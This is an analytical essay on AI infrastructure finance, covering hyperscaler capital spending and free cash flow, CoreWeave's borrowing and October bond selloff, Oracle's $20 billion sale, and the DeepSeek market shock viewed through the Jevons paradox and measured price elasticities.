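In the third year the company spends 39% more than in the second and buys more computing than in any earlier year. But its total computing grows more slowly, and the doubling time lengthens from about eleven months to about fourteen. If performance per dollar had risen another 30% in the third year, the total would have grown by 97%. Slower growth in spending therefore explains a little more than half of the slowdown, and memory prices explain the rest. To keep the total growing at 117%, the company would have needed to spend about $355 billion in the third year, nearly twice as much as in the second.

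If its research computing followed the same path, the time horizon would grow about 22% more slowly in the model that Whitfill and his co-authors use. No one in this example has cancelled a lease or lowered guidance. Forecasters who watch only for spending cuts would miss this kind of slowdown, which is at least as likely as an actual cut.

Software can make up for some of this. Microsoft increased the number of Copilot requests its hardware could handle by more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Meta expects to make its Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. These gains help most with serving customers, but they can also free chips for research.

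### Free cash flow and the plans for 2027

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from operations minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft generated $58 billion and paid $39.4 billion, leaving free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in that quarter.

The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year, by Fitzgerald's count. Most of the fall came in the latest quarter. Amazon's free cash flow went from positive $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over the same period, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

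Alphabet's third quarter shows that a very profitable company can spend more cash than it generates. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that its capex equaled 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Capex wasn't the only reason for the shortfall, since the company also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for its chip sales. But it needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its capex guidance, up from $51.4 billion in the third quarter, which Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports as a record.

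Free cash flow also leaves out some obligations. A company that leases its buildings can look healthier than one that builds them, even if both have committed to the same capacity.

Negative free cash flow means that these companies increasingly need investors' consent to carry out their plans. It doesn't mean that customers are losing interest in AI. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the same quarter, but its shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, wiping out $500 billion of market value. According to Chittum, investors were worried about Google Search, where growth had slowed to 12% from 17% in the previous quarter.

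Search advertising helps pay for Alphabet's chips, so a bad year for advertising could force Alphabet to spend less on AI even if AI customers wanted more. Investors may also reward a company for reporting lower capex. Microsoft's shares rose by more than 8% in July after it announced strong sales and a capex forecast that was lower for accounting reasons.

For now the companies plan to keep increasing their spending. In October Alphabet repeated that its capex would "increase significantly" in 2027. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more", and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 and its free cash flow to stay positive through June. Part of Microsoft's increase will come from deliveries delayed from 2026 and from higher prices for memory and storage, so the increase will overstate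 the growth in new computing capacity.

None of these statements commits a company to a number, and "significantly" could mean 25% or 60%, a difference that matters a great deal for compute. If the four companies raised their spending by 25%, to about $910 billion, investors would probably still call it a boom. But in the example above, a 25% increase in the third year would cut the growth of the company's total computing to 74%.

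### What a demand-led pullback would look like

If weak demand caused a cut in capital-spending guidance, the cut should remain after an analyst adds back leases moved out of capex, deliveries that slipped into the next year, and savings from cheaper components. Adding back the leases eliminates Microsoft's July reduction. If the company's explanation is right, adding back the late deliveries eliminates most of its October reduction. A fall in planned spending for the following year would be stronger evidence of weak demand, because a short delivery delay moves spending into that year.

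The kind of equipment matters too. A company short of power or buildings has to postpone chips it would like to install, while one short of customers will buy fewer chips even though it has powered space for them. Hood's answer in July suggests that Microsoft would respond to weak demand by buying fewer chips. Finished data centers that sit empty would therefore be much worse news than delayed ones.

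If a company lowered its guidance while its cloud growth slowed and it stopped reporting shortages, lack of demand would be the most natural explanation. In October 2026, Microsoft still reported more demand than it could serve, and the cloud businesses of Alphabet and Amazon were growing fast. Falling prices for rented chips would strengthen that explanation, because sellers can't hide a glut with optimistic statements for long.

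A slowdown should also reduce new commitments. If Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments fell for several quarters, the company would be using up old contracts faster than it was signing new ones. That could still reflect a change in one company's strategy, as Microsoft's lease total did in 2025. It would be more worrying if several hyperscalers' commitments fell together and no one else was taking the capacity.

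If a company cut spending because it was short of money, cloud revenue would keep growing and chips would stay expensive to rent, but the company would have negative free cash flow and pay more to borrow. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are closer to that situation than to a shortage of customers. If companies or governments were deliberately limiting spending, they would probably announce the reason. Fitzgerald predicts a trillion dollars of capital spending for 2027 but makes an exception for such "pacing".

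## Borrowing trouble at the companies that rent out AI chips

Neoclouds borrow most of the money for their chips. In October 2026 investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, at prices typical of a company close to default. Less than a month later CoreWeave reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year, and it raised its spending forecast. A company can have more customers than it can serve and still run out of money, so a fall in its bond prices may have little to do with demand for AI.

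### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud has to pay for chips months before anyone pays to use them. It first signs a contract with a customer, such as Meta or OpenAI, that agrees to rent a set amount of computing for several years. Lenders will then advance most of the cost of the equipment, because the customer's payments should be enough to repay them.

CoreWeave arranges these loans deal by deal. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of the loan agreements. A separate subsidiary holds each deal, and the customer's payments go into that deal's own account, from which the lenders get their money first. The loans cover 60 to 90% of the equipment's cost, and CoreWeave draws on them in stages as it buys the equipment. The interest rate is a floating benchmark plus 2.25 to 13 percentage points.

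The parent company has to find the rest of the money. It can sell unsecured bonds, which pay more interest because they give the buyer no claim on particular chips or contracts. CoreWeave's April 2026 bonds pay 9.75%. It can also sell convertible notes, whose holders accept much less interest because they can exchange the notes for shares if the share price rises far enough. CoreWeave sold $3.5 billion of these in April at 1.75%, which saves about $280 million a year in interest compared with the bonds (CoreWeave, 2026). If holders convert the notes, existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company; otherwise, CoreWeave has to repay the notes in cash.

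Some customers also pay CoreWeave in advance. CoreWeave owes no interest on that money, but it must later supply the computing without receiving any more cash for it.

In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion. Only about $8 billion was in the deal subsidiaries. The other $17.9 billion was parent-company debt or money owed to equipment suppliers, and it included $14.5 billion of bonds and convertible notes. So CoreWeave depended heavily on investors who had no collateral and could stop lending whenever they became nervous.

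### Where the money can run short

A simplified example shows how thin the margins can be. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of equipment. It borrows $800 million at 8% against a customer contract and repays the loan in five equal yearly installments. It raises the other $200 million with 10% bonds that fall due after five years. After running costs, the customer's rent brings in $250 million a year for five years. The table shows how much the neocloud must still earn from the used chips to cover its debts, ignoring taxes and head-office costs.

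| Case | Still needed from the used chips |
|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $42 million |
| The site opens six months late, and the customer still rents for five years | $84 million |
| The bonds pay 16% instead of 10% | $102 million |
| The customer leaves after four years | $292 million |
| The customer prepays $200 million, so the neocloud sells no bonds | nothing, with $58 million left over |

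A late site is costly because the neocloud pays interest once it borrows but collects no rent until the chips are running. At the end of September CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract but only about 1.7 gigawatts in use, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Delay can also allow the customer to end the contract. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), an analysis of the company's contracts, puts late delivery first among the ways a deal could unwind.

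Losing a customer does the most damage in the example. CoreWeave has several large customers, but each loan depends on the contracts of one or a few of them, so the strength of the others doesn't directly help that loan's lenders. Under one of the loans, CoreWeave must repay on the original schedule even if the customer shortens its contract or negotiates a lower price, unless the lenders agree to a change. The parent company also guarantees most of these loans, so a problem with one customer can become a problem for the whole company.

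Higher interest rates raise the cost of the floating-rate loans almost at once, but they affect fixed-rate bonds only when the company has to replace them or sell more. CoreWeave will have to refinance a lot of debt soon. The principal it owes in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion during the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43–62% of the $11 billion falls outside the deal loans, so no particular customer contract is set aside to repay it.

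In every case except the last, the neocloud needs its chips to earn something after the first contract ends. If newer chips have made them worthless by then, the neocloud can't repay the bonds from this deal, even if the customer has paid every bill. The rate at which chips lose value is probably the least certain number in neocloud finance, because the current boom hasn't lasted long enough for anyone to know what large fleets of five-year-old AI chips can earn in a weak market.

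### The October selloff

In June 2026 CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of 9.625% bonds due in July 2032, along with €2 billion of euro bonds (CoreWeave, 2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) gives the dollar bonds' initial yield as 9.675%, but CoreWeave sold them at face value, so the yield must have equaled the interest rate.

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price if the company pays everything it owes. When the price falls, the yield rises. By October 14 the April bonds were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Someone who paid $810 for a $1,000 bond would still receive $97.50 a year, or 12% of the purchase price, plus a $190 gain when the bond was repaid, for a yield of more than 15%. The yield passed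 16% the next day, Reuters reported in *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). By November 6 the June bonds were also yielding over 16%, according to a CNBC report summarized in Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026).

CoreWeave's interest bill on these bonds didn't change, because it had already sold them at a fixed rate. But investors would have wanted a similar return on any new bonds, so borrowing another $10 billion would have cost around $1.6 billion a year instead of a little under $1 billion.

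CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on October 14. Over the five trading days to October 16 they lost more than 25%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

The immediate cause is unclear, but *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) suggests that rising interest rates might have played a part. That morning, US inflation figures had come in higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly went above 5.3%. The Federal Reserve had already raised its main rate in September, for the first time since 2023. When investors can earn over 5% by lending to the government, they want a higher return from a loss-making company. Several companies, including the Australian data-center operator Firmus, had also postponed their share listings, which suggested that investors were getting warier of AI valuations.

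Neither Phillips and Peck nor MarketWatch mentions a lost customer or a missed payment. Investors were also selling the bonds of weak borrowers in other industries. The extra yield on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had risen from about 9 percentage points in early May to 12.7. The average for all junk bonds, those rated below investment grade, was only about 3.2 points. CoreWeave is rated in the B category, above CCC, but its bonds were trading like CCC bonds.

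### What the price of default insurance implies

Investors can insure a company's debt with credit default swaps. The buyer pays the seller a yearly fee, and if the company defaults, the seller makes up the loss. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 547 basis points a year at the end of June, 881 on October 12, and around 1,000 by October 15. At 1,000 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $1 million a year.

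The fee can be converted into a probability of default. Suppose that after a default, lenders typically recover 40% of what they are owed. The seller then loses 60 cents for each dollar insured. To break even, the yearly fee has to equal the yearly rate of default multiplied by that loss:

fee = default rate × (1 − recovery)

0.10 = default rate × 0.60

The default rate is about 0.167, or 17% a year. If that rate stays constant and default can happen at any moment, the company's chance of surviving five years is e^(−5 × 0.167), or about 43%, which leaves a 57% chance of default. Reuters puts the chance of default at nearly 63% for the same fee, up from about 30% a year earlier.

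The gap between the two figures could come from the recovery assumption. With 50% recovery, the formula gives 63%, and with 20% it gives 46%. A higher recovery means each default costs the seller less, so defaults must be more likely to justify the same fee. A low recovery is plausible for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, since the deal lenders have first claim on the contracts and chips, and it would imply a default probability below 57%.

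The calculation also leaves out the seller's profit. Sellers want a profit for taking any risk, and especially this one, because CoreWeave would most likely default during a wider slump in AI stocks and credit, when they would be losing money on other investments too. Selling insurance on other neoclouds as well wouldn't spread the risk much, because the same slump would hurt them all. In a panic, many lenders also want insurance at once and few investors want to sell it, so the fee rises even if expected losses haven't.

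If half the 1,000 basis points were compensation of this kind, the underlying default rate would be about 8% a year, and the five-year chance of default would be 34% instead of 57%. The 34% is only an illustration, because nobody can observe the right share directly, but it is still a serious risk. Some of the rise since June may also have come from investors demanding more compensation for the same risk, as they did from other weak borrowers.

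### CoreWeave's results and its new funding plan

On November 10, CoreWeave reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier. Its backlog of contracted future revenue had grown from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. But interest cost $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million, and the company lost $709 million. Its debt was about $46.9 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). It had been $35.6 billion at the end of June.

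Interest equaled 23% of CoreWeave's revenue, almost the same share as a year earlier, so the company's growth had not yet reduced the share of revenue that went to interest. CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, which would again exceed its operating income, even on an adjusted basis that excludes share-based pay.

The backlog is almost three times the debt, and CoreWeave has said that the backlog more than covers all its obligations. That comparison makes the company look stronger than it is, because to earn the $132.5 billion it still has to buy many of the chips, pay for electricity and get the sites running on time. In the third quarter, its operations brought in about $2 billion of cash and it spent $9.4 billion on equipment, leaving a gap of about $7.5 billion. Without customers' advance payments, its operations would have used more cash than they brought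 in.

At the same time, CoreWeave said it would fill the gap differently. At current yields, it would sell no more unsecured bonds at the parent company through 2027, and most of the money would come from deal loans, customer prepayments, suppliers' credit and its own cash flow. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, more than twice what prepayments had contributed in the first nine months of the year. More than $3 billion of the $9 billion relates to equipment already running. CoreWeave also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares.

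The company also did not cut its spending. It now expects capex of $37–39 billion in 2026, up from a forecast of $35–39 billion in August. This guidance is more informative to a forecaster than the bond yield, at least over the next year, although the company had committed part of the 2026 money before October.

The first large test of the plan came in early December, when CoreWeave set terms on a $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for its contract with Meta. Investors had offered more than $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Early talks in November had pointed to a yield of 7–7.5%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

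The prepayments help CoreWeave get through 2027 but reduce what it can collect in later years. Cape Fear Advisors note that where the terms are public, lenders subtract money the customer has already paid when they value a contract, so a large prepayment leaves less future income to borrow against.

### The scare of late 2025

Neocloud debt had already alarmed investors a year earlier. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its capex forecast for that year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, a drop of about 40% at the midpoint. Fortune (2025) reported that the cause was an outside developer who was late with a data center. The affected customer agreed to extend its contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. A headline about the cut could easily have been mistaken for news of an AI slowdown.

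That month Applied Digital, which builds data centers for CoreWeave to rent, had to pay 10% to borrow. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it could raise $1.59 billion at 7% for a CoreWeave site. Four months later, CoreWeave's own bonds were in distress. Lenders changed their minds about these companies twice within a year, while CoreWeave's planned spending nearly tripled, from about $13 billion in 2025 to $38 billion in 2026. A forecaster who had lengthened a timeline because of the first scare would have had to reverse that by summer.

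### Oracle's $20 billion sale

Oracle has a large and profitable software business, but it too is borrowing heavily to build data centers for AI companies. Ehsan (2026) wrote in September, in *Oracle's $40 Billion Financing Plan Signals Risk as Debt Costs Rise*, that Oracle was spending faster than its business could generate cash. Oracle sent the force majeure notice over Project Jupiter the same month.

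In late October Oracle tried to reassure investors by saying that its capital spending would peak in this fiscal year and the next, and that it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. On November 2 it announced a $20 billion sale of shares and bonds, according to Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). If the whole sale counts toward the limit, it leaves no room for further AI financing through fiscal 2030.

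Oracle sold about 86 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the sale, and its new bonds pay between 7% and 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The average US junk bond yielded 8.13% in mid-October. The comparison is rough because it ignores how long each bond runs, but it suggests that even a well-established company had to pay a lot to raise money for AI construction.

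Oracle's shares fell on Monday when it announced the sale. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, took the fall as a sign of growing worry about debt. On Tuesday Oracle's shares rose 6% and CoreWeave's rose 7%. Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, attributed the recovery to relief that Oracle now had the money.

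The spending peak matters more than either move in the shares. Oracle's fiscal years end in May, so its capex should start to fall by mid-2028 at the latest. OpenAI is relying on Oracle for several gigawatts. Once capex starts to fall, Oracle would have to fund further expansion from its own cash or through customers who pay in advance or buy the chips themselves, or other suppliers would have to provide it. The fall may only mean that Oracle will have finished the buildings it has already contracted to supply. But its promise to stop raising money could still limit growth if demand turned out higher than expected.

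### Expensive credit or weak demand

Pessimists see CoreWeave as an early warning for the rest of the industry. Like the hyperscalers, it is betting that customers will pay enough for computing to justify the chips, but it is betting with borrowed money and has no advertising or software business to fall back on. If AI chips earn disappointing returns, the damage should show up at CoreWeave first. Stephanie Link, chief investment strategist at Hightower Advisors, told MarketWatch that junk-bond traders tend to notice problems well before stock investors do. Reuters also cites critics who warn that neoclouds such as CoreWeave would suffer from any cooling in demand while their chips lose value.

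CoreWeave says it can't keep up with demand. In August its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as sold out (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). During the October selloff he told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company, though a chief executive would probably say this whether or not the market was right.

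Rental prices are harder to exaggerate. According to CoreWeave's managers, prices rose about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Older chips, from Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, rented for 30–50% more than in the previous quarter. These figures come from an earnings call, not a published price index, but they are consistent with Oracle's report of renewals above the original price. They also reduce the concern about aging chips, at least for now. In the worked example, chips that rent for more after five years than when they were new would cover the debt in all five cases. However, these prices depend on scarcity and could fall quickly once enough new data centers open.

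CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and capex, but still expects to have a little over 1.85 gigawatts of capacity running at the end of the year. The extra revenue therefore comes mainly from higher prices and a different mix of contracts, which is good evidence of a shortage but not of faster growth in computing.

The gap between CoreWeave's two borrowing rates may be the most useful clue. Lenders wanted about 16% to hold its unsecured bonds and were discussing 7–7.5% for a loan tied to Meta's contract. If they had expected demand for AI computing to collapse, they should have been reluctant to lend against chips at all. They seem to have distrusted the parent company's finances more than the business of renting out chips. The test is imperfect, because Meta can pay its bills even if it doesn't end up needing the computing. A loan tied to a contract with a customer that itself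 depends on investors, such as OpenAI, would be a better test of confidence in AI demand.

This dependence on investors is the weakest part of CoreWeave's reply. The value of its backlog depends on whether its customers can pay, and some of them plan to spend far more than they currently earn. Nvidia, which wants CoreWeave to keep buying chips, also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares this year. If investors lost confidence in AI developers, customers could become unable to pay for contracts that now look like solid demand. So far the evidence fits expensive credit better than weak demand, but a long credit squeeze could eventually cause the weak demand that pessimists already see.

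### What a failure would do to computing capacity

If CoreWeave went bankrupt, most of its installed chips would probably keep running. A default can be as limited as a missed payment, after which the company renegotiates its debts and stays in business. If lenders took over the chips, they would lose the customers' rent by switching them off. The purchase price is already spent, so any owner can make money by running the chips as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. A new owner who bought the chips cheaply could charge less rent. Service might be interrupted during the handover, particularly if CoreWeave's engineers left.

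The greater risk is to capacity that doesn't exist yet. CoreWeave has contracted for almost 2.9 gigawatts more power than it has switched on, and it would struggle to equip those sites if it went bankrupt. Other companies might take over many of them, as Oracle, Meta and others did with the sites that Microsoft abandoned in 2025, but they would have to negotiate new leases and loans first. If credit were tight for everyone, only the richest companies could take over the sites.

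CoreWeave's capital spending for 2026 is about 5% of the hyperscalers' $720–740 billion. Suppose 5% of the industry's new capacity failed to arrive for a year and nobody replaced it. If total capacity would otherwise double every nine months, capacity would end the year about 3% below plan, a delay of around 12 days. This probably overstates the loss, because Nvidia's chips are in short supply and other companies would buy the ones CoreWeave couldn't.

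The loss would be larger for CoreWeave's own customers. If an AI developer had planned to triple its computing in a year and lost the quarter of the increase it expected from CoreWeave, it would end the year with two and a half times its old capacity. That would put it about two months behind its plan, while its competitors might lose nothing.

A wider credit freeze would affect an AI timeline more than the failure of one company. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that described the selloff as one of the clearest market tests yet of private lending to AI infrastructure. The hyperscalers, including Oracle, own about 71% of the world's AI computing. If the owners of the other 29% stopped adding capacity for a year, and their share of new chips matched their share of existing ones, the industry would fall about two and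 a half months behind. This is an extreme case, because some of those owners don't depend on the same lenders.

A delay much longer than that would require the hyperscalers to have trouble borrowing too. That could happen, since three of the four largest now spend more cash than they generate, but they can still borrow on far better terms than CoreWeave. A rise in their borrowing costs, followed by lower spending plans for 2027, would be a much stronger reason to expect slower AI progress than a 16% yield on the bonds of a company that spends a twentieth as much as they do.

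## The DeepSeek market shock and the Jevons paradox

AI companies could also spend less because they had learned to get the same ability from fewer chips. On January 27, 2025, many investors acted as if that was about to happen, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had reported training a strong model for under $6 million. Within weeks, though, the largest cloud companies were planning to spend more than ever. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether using a resource more efficiently lowers or raises its total use. For AI computing, the answer is less certain than either side suggested at the time.

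### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, V3 matched leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1.

V3 is cheap to train and run partly because of a design called mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. This reduces the number of calculations per token.

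The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek based this figure on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta needed 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). By that comparison, DeepSeek used about one-eleventh of the chip time.

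The $5.576 million covers only V3's official training. DeepSeek said in the same report that it excluded earlier research and test experiments. The figure also leaves out R1, staff pay and the cost of keeping the chips for the rest of the year. Renting DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $36 million. If DeepSeek divided its research computing as OpenAI did in 2024, with a tenth going to final training runs, the computing behind V3 would have cost around $56 million. That is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have divided its computing quite differently.

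The claim was still believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had combined efficient methods well, but the usual relationship between a model's size, its data and the computing it needs still held.

### The share-price fall

DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for about a month when markets reacted. During that month, DeepSeek released R1 and its app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's store, as Fortune (2025) reported.

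Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86% on Monday, January 27, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The $589 billion loss was the largest one-day loss of value by a company in US stock-market history. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's, from September 2024, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Fortune reported falls of more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% at the chip manufacturer TSMC and nearly 8% at ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Some of Fortune's figures may be based on the day's lows rather than closing prices.

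### From cheap models to fewer chips

The case for selling Nvidia went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek trained a model close to the best for a small fraction of the usual cost.
2. Other developers can do the same.
3. They will therefore need fewer chips than they had planned to buy.
4. The hyperscalers will cut their capital spending, and Nvidia will sell less.

DeepSeek's low cost of $5.6 million was real, but it covered only the final training run. Many people compared it with hyperscalers' capital spending, such as a $75 billion annual budget, which pays for years of experiments, training runs and service to customers.

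Other developers could also copy much of DeepSeek's work, because the company published its methods and let anyone download V3. But that made rivals with far more chips more efficient too.

The weakest step in the argument is from greater efficiency to fewer chips, because it assumes that developers want a fixed level of model capability. A developer that gets ten times as much from each chip can train the model it had planned with a tenth of the chips, or use all of them to train a much better one, and competition favors the better model. DeepSeek itself still wanted more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

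R1 also needed more computing per answer than an ordinary chatbot because it wrote out its reasoning. On the day of the crash, Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work as an example of "Test Time Scaling", or using more computing on each answer to improve it. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but it described R1 correctly.

Nvidia could lose sales to other chip designers even if total spending held up. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* attributed the selloff to worries about competition. The fall in Nvidia's shares was therefore not a reliable forecast of how much computing the world would buy.

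### Nadella's reply and the spending plans

Satya Nadella answered the same day on social media: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He wrote that as AI got cheaper and easier to get, people would use far more of it. Fortune reported that Bank of America analysts made a similar argument on Tuesday, predicting that companies would adopt AI faster as models became smarter and cheaper.

Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers and needed investors to believe that customers would fill them. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* observes that it is easy to see why technology executives would like the Jevons paradox. Nadella could still be right, but the companies' actual spending is a better test.

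Within weeks of the DeepSeek shock, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta issued 2025 capital-spending forecasts that they later exceeded. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the four largest US cloud providers' spending plans for the year at about $325 billion, well above what they spent in 2024.

The early forecasts are weak evidence because companies had chosen many of the 2025 projects before anyone outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. Investors were probably still nervous in late February, when TD Cowen reported Microsoft's cancelled leases. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later provided better evidence. It recorded steady growth in chip sales through October 2026, without the drop in purchases that investors had feared.

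### Jevons's argument about coal

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would exhaust its coal faster because steam engines had become much more efficient, although many people expected the coal to last longer. An engine that burned less coal for the same work made steam power cheaper, so people would build more engines and find new uses for them. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* quotes his prediction that Britain would "contract to her former littleness".

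Economists call the general pattern a rebound effect. People respond to an efficiency gain by using more, which cancels some of the saving. A driver with a more efficient car may drive further but still buy less fuel than before. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case in which the extra use outweighs the saving, so total use of the resource rises.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a survey that distinguishes direct, indirect and economy-wide rebounds. For AI, a direct rebound would be a company asking its chatbot more questions because each one costs less. An indirect rebound would be the company spending the savings on something else that needs computing, such as generating video. An economy-wide rebound would include new businesses that are viable only when AI is cheap. Most measurements for AI capture the direct effect over a short period, so they could miss much of the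 total.

### When efficiency raises total use

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g, so each task needs 1/g as much computing. Suppose also that the price of a task falls in step and that the elasticity is a constant e. Buyers then ask for g^e times as many tasks. Multiplying the number of tasks by the computing each one needs gives the change in total computing:

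change in compute use = g^e × (1/g) = g^(e − 1)

The table shows the result of a tenfold efficiency gain, with each quantity as a multiple of its old level.

| Elasticity e | Tasks done | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people do about three times as many tasks, and total computing falls to about a third. Without this rebound it would have fallen to a tenth, so the rebound cancels about a quarter of the saving. With an elasticity of 1, the rebound cancels the whole saving. Above 1, total computing rises, which is the Jevons paradox. If the price of computing doesn't change, spending on it changes by the same factor.

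If the elasticity were 0.8 instead of 1.3, compute use would fall by 37% instead of doubling. The formula also treats e as fixed, but economists define elasticity for very small price changes, as *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) does. An elasticity measured from price differences of a few percent is therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of a 90% price drop.

### How fast AI has become cheaper

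AI prices have fallen quickly or hardly at all, depending on what counts as the product. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year across different tests and scores. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for instance, fell 40-fold a year.

Zhang and colleagues use weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. After adjusting for ability, speed and other features, they find that prices fell 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. But the average price buyers paid fell only 17% a year, because many moved to better models. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and the savings mostly came from new models that offered more for the money.

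Much of the decline in model prices has been among cheaper models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but finds no such trend for the most capable models.

DeepSeek's prices were about a tenth of its competitors', but posted prices on OpenRouter barely moved in the eight weeks from January 20, 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. The price of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never changed, and the model still accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on the platform in early 2025. That share fell by three quarters within four weeks after Anthropic released a better model in late February.

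### Measured elasticities

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the more careful estimates of the effect of price. It compares companies that run the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices, which removes most of the quality differences that would otherwise hide that effect. The data cover 32,539 combinations of model, provider and day.

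Their simplest comparison, which ignores differences between models, gives an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing providers of the same model gives 1.08, and also accounting for lasting differences between providers gives 1.11, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

Demirer and his co-authors draw the opposite conclusion from Nadella's for the short run, although an elasticity of 1.11 seems to support him. If one provider cuts its price and customers switch to it from another provider of the same model, its sales rise while total use stays the same. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be lower than 1.11 and is probably below 1. They also warn that OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the provider, so part of the response comes from an algorithm. Over several years the response could be much larger, because companies need time to find uses for cheap AI and build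 products around it.

Other estimates are mostly lower. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and colleagues (2026) compared models and found that those priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07. That figure is weak evidence about the Jevons paradox, because cheap models are often worse and people may avoid them for that reason. Zhang and colleagues adjust for measured ability and estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They think even this may be too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks don't measure.

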